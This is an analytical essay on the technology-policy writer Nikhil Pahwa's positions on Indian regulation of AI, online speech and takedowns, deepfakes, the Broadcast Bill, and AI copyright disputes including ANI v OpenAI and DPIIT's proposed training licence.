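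The exemption is narrower than his summary of it. It covers only data that the person published herself or that someone else had a legal duty to publish, so a photo that a friend posted stays within the Act. An altered picture is arguably new data about her, which she never made public. The exemption applies only to this Act, so the constitutional right to privacy and the criminal law on obscenity still apply. The Act also removed little existing protection, since India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data already excluded information in the public domain. Section 3 was not yet in force when Pahwa wrote, because the government had given companies 18 months from November 2025 to prepare for most of the Act.

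He also says that people who post photos on X have no protection, because its terms let X "adapt, modify, publish" their content and let others do the same. This goes too far by his own reasoning, because if X's terms can't override the law to shift liability to users, they can't cancel a woman's legal protection from harassment either.

### Tools for people under attack

Two years before the Grok images, a journalist asked Pahwa what India could do about online abuse of LGBTQI people. He said he had no solutions specific to that community, but in *Two ideas for social media platforms to protect users* (2024) he proposed two changes that would help anyone under attack. The first was a safe mode that users could switch on with a click. They could keep posting, but others couldn't tag them or comment on their posts. The second was a way to report mass targeting. The user would mark the period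 of the attack, and the platform would examine every account and post involved, so the victim wouldn't have to read and report each one. He also wanted reviewers who understand local languages and slang.

A safe mode that also blocked Grok's replies would have kept the altered pictures from appearing under a woman's own posts, but someone could still have copied her photo and asked Grok to alter it elsewhere on X.

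## How far does he think the Indian government should control AI and online speech?

Pahwa accepts that the state should help make AI safe and should get some material off the internet quickly. He objects mostly to how Indian officials do this, through letters of doubtful legal force, secret orders and rules they write faster than courts can review. He has said far more about government control over speech than about control over AI models.

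### Permission to launch a model

On 1 March 2024, days after the row over Gemini's answer about Modi, MeitY sent platforms an advisory, a letter setting out what it expected of them. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that the letter told platforms to get the ministry's "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to "users on the Indian Internet". *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) lists further demands, including a pop-up warning users that answers might be wrong and metadata that would make AI content traceable.

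Three days later the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission, according to Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*. Pahwa replied on X the same day, in a post reproduced in currentday's *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval*. He asked how an advisory could be legally binding, how the IT Act supported it, how it excluded start-ups and what "untested" meant. He also wrote "I appreciate your focus on safety in AI" and asked for a public consultation, so he was objecting to the advisory's legal basis and vagueness, not its aim.

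They were good questions. A start-up's lawyer can't safely rely on a minister's post to narrow the scope of an official letter. A company can also test a model for months and still find that it invents facts, so "under-tested" and "unreliable" are different faults. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* confirms that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. The ministry had conceded this while calling its advisory the "future of regulation", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*.

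On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the demand for permission and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. Pahwa does not appear to have commented publicly on the replacement. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the quick reversal as a sign of the government's agility. That is generous, since the kind of consultation Pahwa wanted would probably have exposed the problems before any company had to worry about them.

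People who want a stricter AI law could also use his questions, because an Act of Parliament would be binding and could define its terms. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the government told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time MeitY's blueprint for a Digital India Act mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". Pahwa does not seem to have published a view on India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 or on the AI law that the government has been considering in 2026.

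### Open models and the nuclear bomb

A permission rule is hardest to apply to open models, because anyone can download them and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. At a MediaNama discussion in June 2023, someone said that open-sourcing AI is like giving everyone a nuclear bomb. In *Open Source vs Proprietary AI*, Pahwa (2024) disagreed, "given the enablement that generative AI tools provide". He argued that open models spread access, let outsiders study them for bias, and make possible tools that companies won't build because there is no money in them. He said closed models risk concentrating power in a few rich organisations. He conceded that open models are easier to misuse and harder to patch.

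This answers only half of the comparison. A ban would sacrifice thousands of everyday uses of a language model, whereas a nuclear bomb has none. But the speaker was presumably worried about the worst user, and the benefits to everyone else don't limit what that user can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats both sides fairly. Open weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but they also remove the gatekeeper who might refuse to help with a bioweapon.

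Brooks (2025) argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that even the most capable models should be open, and warns of "digital feudalism" if they are not. It's unclear whether Pahwa would go that far, because he was writing in January 2024 about much weaker models and left open how to prevent the misuse of future ones.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

Pahwa expected 2024 to bring India's "Deep Fake Elections". In *The real problem with AI fakery* (2024), his summary of an article for the Times of India, he lists fraud, hate speech and political manipulation as harms, and treats the coming vote as the most urgent reason to act. The government was also worried. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Chandrasekhar said India had "woken up earlier" than other countries to the danger.

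Pahwa proposed modest remedies for deepfakes: public awareness campaigns, research into detection, and a duty on platforms to remove them on a "best efforts" basis. He opposed making platforms liable for every fake they missed, because detection is never perfect and "no platform can survive the ensuing liability". He thought mandatory watermarks were of little use on their own, since people have tools to remove them. He also feared that fakes on WhatsApp would become an excuse to end the encryption that keeps messages private.

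In *Deepfakes and elections* (2024), Pahwa concluded that "holding safe harbor to ransom" was the wrong approach, for a technical reason he credited to Gautham Koorma, a speaker at a MediaNama discussion. A platform can store a hash of each known fake, a short code computed from the file, and compare new uploads against the list. But platforms re-encode the videos people post, and if a video has also been slightly edited, the codes may no longer match.

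New fakes are even harder to identify, because the platform has nothing to compare them with and must rely on a detector. As a hypothetical example, if users post 10 million videos a day, 1,000 of them are deepfakes and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, it would catch 990 fakes and wrongly flag about 100,000 genuine videos. A platform that must pay for each fake it misses, but not for each genuine video it removes, will delete most of what the detector flags.

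His forecast for the election looks exaggerated in hindsight. *Deepfakes during Elections* (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024) reports that only 2 per cent of the items checked in a large collaborative fact-checking project during the campaign were AI-generated. That figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and it doesn't measure how many people each fake persuaded. Still, if deepfakes had dominated the election, the share should have been much higher.

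His other complaint, that the planned rules would penalise platforms for leaving fakes up but not the people who made them, has held up better. Shivam Shankar Singh, another speaker at the same discussion, had said that the Election Commission brought few disinformation cases against politicians and that these were eventually dropped or withdrawn. The commission has since issued three advisories on synthetic media. The first, in May 2024, fell well short of the accountability Pahwa wanted. It was a request that parties not let their own accounts circulate unlawful fakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*.

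### Three hours to remove a post

The amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, put still more of the work on platforms. They must label "synthetically generated information", the rules' term for AI-made or AI-altered content, and attach data that makes it traceable. They must also use automated tools against illegal AI content. MeitY dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover 10 per cent of an image or of a clip's running time, and now requires only that content be "prominently labelled", as Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* reported. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown* gives the new deadlines:

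| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey a government takedown order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate images shared without consent | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve a user's grievance | 15 days | 7 days |

Pahwa told Bloomberg that companies would need round-the-clock monitoring centres because enforcement was shifting towards platforms rather than users. Slashdot's *India's New Social Media Rules* quotes the Bloomberg report. He gave his full criticism that April in an interview with The Wire, *The Building of a Censorship Infrastructure*.

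Pahwa described two legal routes for removing a post. Under section 69A of the IT Act, the government can order a platform to block content, in secret and without telling the user. Under section 79, an agency notifies the platform that a post is illegal, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the post up. Officials send these notices through Sahyog, a government portal that by his count connects 33 states and 7 central agencies to 72 companies. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) reports that the government added the portal to the rules in October 2025.

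Platforms used to have time to contest an order unless it was an emergency. Now, Pahwa said, "Everything is an emergency order." He linked the three-hour limit to section 69A, but it is in the IT Rules and so applies to section 79 notices, where his point also holds. X told the Karnataka High Court that it had received 29,000 orders in six months, or about 160 a day. The shorter deadline leaves almost no time to ask a lawyer about a doubtful order, so the safe choice for the platform is to remove the post. The technology analyst Prasanto K Roy, also quoted by Slashdot, called the result "perhaps the most extreme takedown regime in any democracy".

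The government's main argument is the need for speed. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) points out that deepfakes and intimate images spread within minutes, so after 36 hours the damage is done. Pahwa made the same point about X's slow handling of complaints over Grok, and he accepts the argument at least for intimate images posted without consent. In those cases, he told The Wire, "the entire machinery must act fast". He thinks judges should decide on speech that people can reasonably argue about, with transparency about what the government has asked for. He admitted that courts couldn't cope with the present volume and that he had no full solution.

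It is unclear where Pahwa would draw the line. When his interviewer asked whether fake news, trolling and hate speech should come down immediately, he said "Yes, absolutely", then added intimate images and called these "very clear deterministic situations". Fake news is seldom clear, however, and elsewhere in the interview he objects to the government deciding which reports about itself are false. He most likely meant only the clear cases, but that approach depends on who identifies them.

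Good evidence supports his worry about misuse. OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026) reports that the blocked accounts include those of independent journalists, popular satirists and an opposition legislator. Pahwa objects especially to blocking whole accounts, because that removes a user's lawful past posts and prevents future ones on the assumption that they will be illegal. Secrecy makes such blocking hard to measure. Surya's *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (2026) describes an unanswered freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices, and reports that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police. Pahwa contrasts India with Kuwait, which he says at least put up a page naming the ministry behind a block and explaining how to challenge it.

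### When an advisory becomes an order

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published another draft, which would settle the question Pahwa had put to Chandrasekhar two years earlier. Platforms would have to follow the ministry's advisories and guidance as part of the due diligence required for safe harbour. If this had been law in March 2024, a platform that launched an "under-tested" model without permission could have put its safe harbour at risk because of a letter that the ministry withdrew two weeks later.

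Pahwa objects that the government can issue an advisory without anyone's approval, whereas ministers must lay rules before Parliament. He also criticised two other proposals in the draft, which would let the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting act against ordinary users who comment on the news and set up an inter-departmental committee that could act on its own initiative. He compared the committee to an earlier plan for a government fact-checking unit, which the Bombay High Court had struck down as unconstitutional. He said that case took a year, and that the government had issued two more sets of rules by then.

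The ministries called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", according to Mondaq (2026). Platforms need to know what a rule means in practice, and guidance that everyone may ignore does little to help them. But a ministry that wants its guidance to be binding can write it into a rule and lay that rule before Parliament.

Pahwa attended a meeting about the draft with MeitY's secretary. Like the digital rights group SFLC.in (2026), he called for the draft to be withdrawn. He also said the government should dismantle the whole "infrastructure of censorship" built up since 2021. Because the ministry planned to keep the meeting confidential, he published the 70 questions he had sent to it. The government first allowed 15 days for comments, although its own policy sets a minimum of 30, and later extended the deadline to 29 April. Pahwa thought the result was already decided and called the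 consultation "a farce".

He presents this as a habit of more than one party. He recalled that Kapil Sibal, a minister in the previous government, had wanted to screen social media posts before they were published. He said Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, had blackened his Twitter picture in protest against censorship.

### Users, platforms and the state

These objections stem from a view he set out in *The balance of power between users, platforms and the government needs a reset* (2024). He wrote it in the week or so after France arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, while a Brazilian judge was threatening to block X. Mark Zuckerberg had also just disclosed that American officials had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19.

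Pahwa argues that governments use real crimes on platforms, such as terrorism and child abuse, to justify weakening safe harbour and reading private messages, although illegal material is typically a small share of what platforms carry. Platforms, he says, give in to this pressure or act on their own politics. Power therefore shifts between governments and platforms, and users have little of it because neither has to answer to them. He wants the law to protect platforms as carriers of speech and to protect users from platforms' own decisions. He would do this through clear rules, transparency from both governments and platforms, and some globally agreed principles.

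Pahwa explains the problem more convincingly than he defends his solution. He himself observes that supporting the LGBTQI movement may be illegal in Saudi Arabia but not in India, and governments with such different laws are unlikely to agree on much about speech. Transparency is the more practical half of his proposal, since India could publish its blocking orders without waiting for other countries.

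The draft Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill is an example of the government control Pahwa fears. The government released the first version in November 2023 to replace the 1995 cable television law. The minister, Anurag Thakur, promised a "unified, future-focused approach" that would cover streaming as well as television, according to JURIST's *India government introduces draft bill to regulate broadcasting and digital media* (2023). In *On the Broadcast Bill and its impact on online streaming* (2024), Pahwa counted 67 matters on which the Bill left officials to write the rules. He also objected that it restricted content in the "public interest". Public interest is not among the grounds on which the Constitution lets the state limit speech, which include public order, decency and defamation.

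In 2024 the ministry privately showed a second draft to selected companies. The Quint reported that Pahwa had obtained its contents. His article *Outdated mindset driving India's Broadcast Bill needs an update* (2024) explained them using the American YouTuber MrBeast as an example. MrBeast would have to register with the Indian government as a broadcaster and join a self-regulatory body chaired by a retired judge. He would also need a committee that included advocates for women, children and minorities to certify each video before he uploaded it. People who post about current affairs would not need the committee but would have the other duties, and a blogger abroad with Google advertisements might count as a "Digital News Broadcaster". Pahwa argued that burdens heavy enough to make people give up are "by themselves a form of censorship".

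The draft Bill left blank the audience threshold that would have determined how many small creators it covered, so his warning about them was reasonable, but the effect was not known. One of his examples is also wrong. He wrote that HuffPost and Yahoo News left India after the IT Rules of 2021, but HuffPost closed its Indian edition in November 2020, and Yahoo attributed its exit to limits on foreign ownership.

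The ministry argued for consistency, saying that a single framework would make regulation clearer, as PRS Legislative Research summarises it. It does seem odd for a programme to face one set of rules on cable and another online. Pahwa replied that streaming is "pull content", which people seek out and watch in private. His argument works for a film on Netflix but less well for a feed in which an algorithm picks the next video for millions of people, though that hardly justifies making each creator set up a committee.

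The ministry withdrew the second draft in August 2024 after protests from creators and news sites. In his *Statement on the withdrawal of the draft Broadcast Bill in India* (2024), Pahwa welcomed this but predicted that the ministry would keep seeking control over online news and streaming, because courts were hearing claims that the IT Rules had no basis in law. He thought social media users would be harder for it to include. The draft rules of March 2026 would cover those users without a Bill.

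### Firm with X, wary of officials

In January 2026 Pahwa wanted the IT ministry (MeitY) to be firmer with X over its chatbot, Grok. Three months later he complained that officials had harangued platforms until they stopped resisting. The two positions are compatible if what matters is who is speaking. The government can hold X to the law over what Grok itself posts without silencing any user, but when it makes X delete a user's joke, it forces the company to censor someone else's speech.

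That defence has gaps. Many of the swimsuit pictures may have been legal, so not all of them are clear cases of the kind where he wants fast action. An official would have to judge which ones broke the rules. The ministry also pressured X mainly by threatening its safe harbour, a tactic he had called a ransom in 2024. If the ministry learns to use that threat firmly over Grok, it can do the same over satire.

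He could close the gaps by asking the government to take X to court, publish its demands and let a judge decide. That would fit everything he has said about official discretion, but he has not proposed it for Grok. It would also cause delay, a problem he takes seriously elsewhere. A contested hearing would take weeks at least, while the rules now allow two hours to remove an intimate image.

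## What does he think AI companies owe publishers and creators?

Pahwa wants AI companies to ask permission before they train on someone's work, and the law to protect publishers from AI summaries that replace their articles. He has said much less about how the law should do this. His fullest statement is *On Perplexity and the challenge it poses for Digital Media* (2024), which the Economic Times also ran in edited form.

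Perplexity, an "answer engine", responds to questions about the news by finding articles, taking facts from them and writing a short account with links to its sources. Users can then ask follow-up questions. Pahwa admits that he sometimes reads the news this way and finds the format easy to understand. As a publisher, he worries that readers who already have the answer have little reason to visit the site that did the reporting, which then loses advertising revenue and the chance to sell subscriptions. Forbes had just accused Perplexity of "cynical theft" for republishing its work, and Pahwa had similar complaints about Google's AI summaries.

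He objects to some services that copy news sites, but not all. Publishers let search engines copy their pages because search results send them readers. He thinks Wikipedia, which also compiles facts from the news, leads people to the original articles, while Perplexity hides them behind an extra tab.

### One article, three uses

Suppose a reporter at a small news site spends a week establishing that a phone company has overcharged its customers. An AI company copies the article, along with millions of others, to train a model. Later, when someone asks an answer engine about the phone company, it fetches the article and restates the findings in four sentences. A YouTuber shows one paragraph on screen for ten seconds and argues that the reporter got it wrong.

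Pahwa thinks the AI company needed the site's permission for the training. "There needs to be a permission check," he wrote, because being free to read something doesn't make it free to copy. Pranesh Prakash, a former research director at the Centre for Internet and Society, had compared AI tools to a person who reads something and retells it in their own words. Pahwa replied that a machine can take in and imitate so much that its impact is out of all proportion to a human reader's. That is a fair reason for the law to treat the two differently. But most of the impact comes from what people do with the model afterwards, and the reporter's site would lose very few readers to a model that nobody could ask about the news.

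He concedes that the four-sentence summary does not violate copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts, and he thinks society benefits when anyone can report them again. He calls the summary plagiarism instead because it adds "zero original value", meaning no reporting and no new context. Plagiarism is an odd word for it, since the word usually means hiding the source, and Perplexity lists its sources, though in an inconvenient way.

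His economic argument is stronger. If the site can't recover the cost of a week's reporting, it will stop doing that kind of work, and the answer engine will have nothing to summarise. Pahwa calls this a gap in copyright law that needs fixing, but doesn't say how to fix it. A ban on restating another outlet's facts would also stop newspapers from following up each other's scoops. A rule covering only automated summaries might avoid that, but he hasn't proposed one.

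Pahwa thinks the YouTuber probably did not infringe copyright, because criticism of a short extract is fair dealing. He explained this reasoning a year later, when the news agency ANI began demanding money for such clips.

### Permission, payment or neither

Pahwa complains that AI companies use publishers' work without compensation, but he rejects two common ways for publishers to get paid. He opposes the "link taxes" of Canada and Australia, which were meant to make Google and Meta pay publishers for links. He argues that links bring publishers readers and that the internet depends on links. He also opposes publishers selling articles to AI companies, calling it "an exercise in feeding the beast that is devouring them".

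The advice against licensing deals is hard for a single publisher to follow. If one newspaper refuses and its competitors sign, the answer engine can get most of the same facts from them, and the newspaper has given up the money for nothing. Refusal works only if many publishers refuse together or if a publisher has stories nobody else can match. A small site loses less by refusing, mainly because an AI company is unlikely to offer it a deal.

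Publishers can also put instructions on their sites telling AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Pahwa says that crawlers often ignore these instructions and that publishers can't keep up with perhaps ten new language models a day. The number of models overstates the work, because most are adapted from existing ones and don't have their own crawlers. But publishers still have to find and refuse each crawler, and Pahwa wants AI companies to ask for permission instead.

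Pahwa also cares about permission for reasons other than money. In *On OpenAI and the use of AI in warfare* (2024), he called OpenAI's decision to allow military work "a worrying development", especially because the company had scraped so much publicly available data. Someone who posted recipes might not mind helping a chatbot plan dinner, but might refuse to help an army. A royalty wouldn't resolve that objection, and India's data protection law wouldn't help much either, since it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves.

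Ghost lists his 31 March 2026 newsletter post, "What AI cannot steal from creators", but the title alone doesn't show whether he now sees new business models as an answer.

### A licence that owners cannot refuse

On 8 December 2025 the Indian government published a plan that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, as long as they paid for it. A committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright policy, drew up the plan. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, explains that the committee rejected both a free exception for AI training, which large technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators wanted.

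Under the plan, every AI developer would get a mandatory blanket licence to train on any work it had lawfully accessed, so it would presumably still have to pay to get past a paywall. Owners could not opt out. Storyboard18's *India's AI copyright gamble* reports that the developer would owe royalties only once it commercialised the model or a service based on it. A central non-profit body would then collect the money for all owners, including non-members, according to The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025).

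How much a small publisher receives would depend on how the body divides the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 10 billion rupees from a model and pays a 1 per cent royalty, creating a pool of 100 million rupees. If the developer trained on a billion works and the body pays the same for each, a news site with 5,000 articles would receive 500 rupees, which is what MediaNama paid for a month's hosting when it started. Under a formula that gave more weight to news, the site would receive more and other owners less.

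Nasscom, a technology industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had one seat on the committee and dissented. The Hindu reported that Nasscom said publishers should be able to opt out and warned that a blanket licence could expose companies to further disputes. Nasscom's alternative would give publishers more control than DPIIT's plan but less than Pahwa wants, because an AI company could train on anything until the owner objected.

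Critics of the plan on the creators' side object to being forced to sell. Stephens (2026), in *India's Proposed Compulsory Licensing Scheme for AI Training*, warns that it could be "the worst of all worlds". *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* asks why the committee went so far to reward an intermediary rather than authors. Takshashila (2026), a policy think tank, argues that a single official body can't know the right price for training data, and that the paperwork might put off genuine creators. It also doubts that the money would reach them, citing a labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had been collected but not paid out.

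The best argument for the plan is that most small publishers have no bargaining power. OpenAI might negotiate with a national newspaper, but it has little reason to negotiate with a site that has 5,000 articles. DPIIT's body would owe that site money even if the site never joined, though it's unclear whether the sum would be worth the paperwork.

Pahwa does not appear to have published a view on the proposal. It would not provide the permission check he asked for in 2024, and it deals with training, while he worries more about summaries. DPIIT took comments on the proposal until early February 2026. It would require changes to the Copyright Act and was still a proposal in July, when the Delhi High Court gave its first ruling on AI training.

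### ANI v OpenAI

ANI (Asian News International) sells text and video to other news organisations. It was the first Indian media house to sue OpenAI for copyright infringement, according to Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*. The case first came before the court in November 2024. ANI claimed that OpenAI had infringed its copyright by copying and storing its articles for training and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

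In June 2025, Pahwa wrote in *YouTube's copyright strikes system is broken* that ANI's lawsuit was "a case I hope they win". He thought no news publication or agency would survive if AI companies could use its work for training and especially for summaries.

Six other organisations took sides in the case. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* lists the Digital News Publishers Association, the Indian Music Industry and the Federation of Indian Publishers on ANI's side. Broadband India Forum, the start-up Flux Labs and a policy group supported OpenAI. The music companies' lawyer made much the same point as Pahwa, that putting a work online does not license others to copy it.

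On 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the trial. His judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), gives a provisional view that does not bind the court that finally decides the case.

The judge first rejected the claim about ChatGPT's answers. ANI's examples came from articles it published after OpenAI finished training the models, so ChatGPT could not have memorised them and had probably fetched them from the web. In one example, ANI asked ChatGPT what the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra had said about his Pakistani rival, then asked what "exactly" she had said. ChatGPT gave part of a quotation from ANI's article. The judge called the second request adversarial, which seems harsh, since an ordinary reader might well ask the same thing. He also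 held that the words belonged to Chopra's mother, not ANI, even though ANI had translated them from Hindi. He found no substantial similarity between ANI's articles and the answers as a whole.

For training, the judge relied on the part of section 52 that allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", which he held can cover a commercial company. He then asked whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether that use harmed ANI's market and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. All three points favoured OpenAI. ANI had brought no evidence that it had lost subscribers or revenue, and the judge thought that ChatGPT's summaries, which link to the source, did not replace ANI's articles.

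The judge also noted that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not. ANI replied that its subscribers publish the same material on their own sites, and the judge said those subscribers could block the crawlers too. Because ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, he thought money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. The offer is awkward for Pahwa, who supports ANI but had urged publishers four months earlier not to sign such deals.

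The court's legal reasoning on summaries is close to what Pahwa wrote in 2024, that facts are free and restating them is not infringement. They disagree about how summaries affect the market. The judge found that summaries did ANI no harm largely because ANI failed to prove any, and a wire agency that earns much of its money from subscribing news organisations is not the best test. A small site that depends on visits could compare its traffic before and after Google began showing summaries. The judgment on summaries is also less settled than it looks, because the judge concluded that the answers in this case, which were based on fetched articles, did not infringe copyright, even though he said ANI had not pleaded that question.

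He added that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if the developer needed licences from many sources. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan presents this as a disagreement with DPIIT. It is a stronger objection to Pahwa's permission check, since DPIIT proposed a single licence partly to spare developers thousands of deals. The finding of fair dealing is more of a problem for DPIIT. If training is already lawful without a licence, Parliament would have to remove that freedom before it could make AI companies pay.

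*ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on SpicyIP, a blog about Indian intellectual property law, welcomed the ruling for emphasizing the public interest and users' rights, and noted that interim orders in such cases are often very influential. In *OpenAI ruling shifts India's AI copyright fight from training to outputs*, Patel (2026) expects future disputes to be about what models produce.

Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for "fair dealing", not American "fair use". The judge had said the American four-factor test doesn't apply in India, but he cited American rulings on AI training to support his view. The court asked OpenAI to respond on 15 September, and the appeal appears to be pending. Pahwa does not seem to have commented publicly on the July ruling.

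### Ten seconds of someone else's video

Pahwa defended YouTubers against ANI in the same article in which he wished the agency well against OpenAI. Many of them comment on the news and use short clips of ANI's footage, often 4 to 15 seconds in a video of 15 minutes or more. ANI was filing copyright strikes against them, and YouTube can delete a channel after three.

The Reporters' Collective's *ANI finds business niche in copyright claims against YouTubers* found that ANI was using this threat to sell year-long licences. ANI demanded between 1.5 and 1.8 million rupees, and one man said he had paid the full amount to save his channel. MediaNama heard of demands as high as 4 million.

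Pahwa thought most of these clips were fair dealing, because the YouTubers added criticism or commentary and nobody would watch their videos as a substitute for ANI's footage. But he said ANI had every right to enforce its copyright and to treat YouTubers as a new market. BestMediaInfo's *Piracy is not free speech* makes ANI's case more forcefully. ANI pays for cameras and crews, and many YouTubers earn advertising money from videos that use its footage. That would justify a fee for a video made up mostly of ANI's footage, but it is a weak reason to charge more than a million rupees for a few seconds. Pahwa said that if ANI had saved up violations and filed three strikes at once to extract payment, it had misused the strike system.

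He blamed YouTube most, for giving copyright owners a "blunt instrument" that American copyright law doesn't require. He suggested that YouTube suspend the three-strike rule for minimal use, such as less than 10 seconds in a video of over 10 minutes, and stop deleting channels automatically. Some of the clips he was defending would exceed that limit.

He also urged YouTubers to contest the strikes and suggested a legal defence fund run by Digipub, an association of digital publishers. He pointed out that users dispute fewer than 1 per cent of the claims made through YouTube's automated matching system and win over 70 per cent of those disputes. The people who dispute claims probably have the best cases, though, so other users may win less often, and a YouTuber who contests a strike may end up in court.

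Pahwa applies the same test to the clips and to AI summaries. He asks whether the new work adds something and whether people will use it in place of the original. A critic who shows ten seconds of footage passes, while an answer engine that restates a whole article fails. Both conclusions suit Pahwa as the editor of a news site that loses readers to summaries and needs to quote other people's work. But he says he received legal threats on the day MediaNama published its story about the clips.

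The test doesn't explain why training should need permission. The YouTuber didn't ask ANI for permission either, and a model that never displays an article no more replaces it than a ten-second clip does. Pahwa has to rely on scale, or on the argument that training makes the harmful summaries possible. But an answer engine fetches the article when someone asks about it, so it could summarise the reporter's story about the phone company even if no model had trained on it. If ANI won only its claim about training, publishers would still face the summaries that worry Pahwa most.
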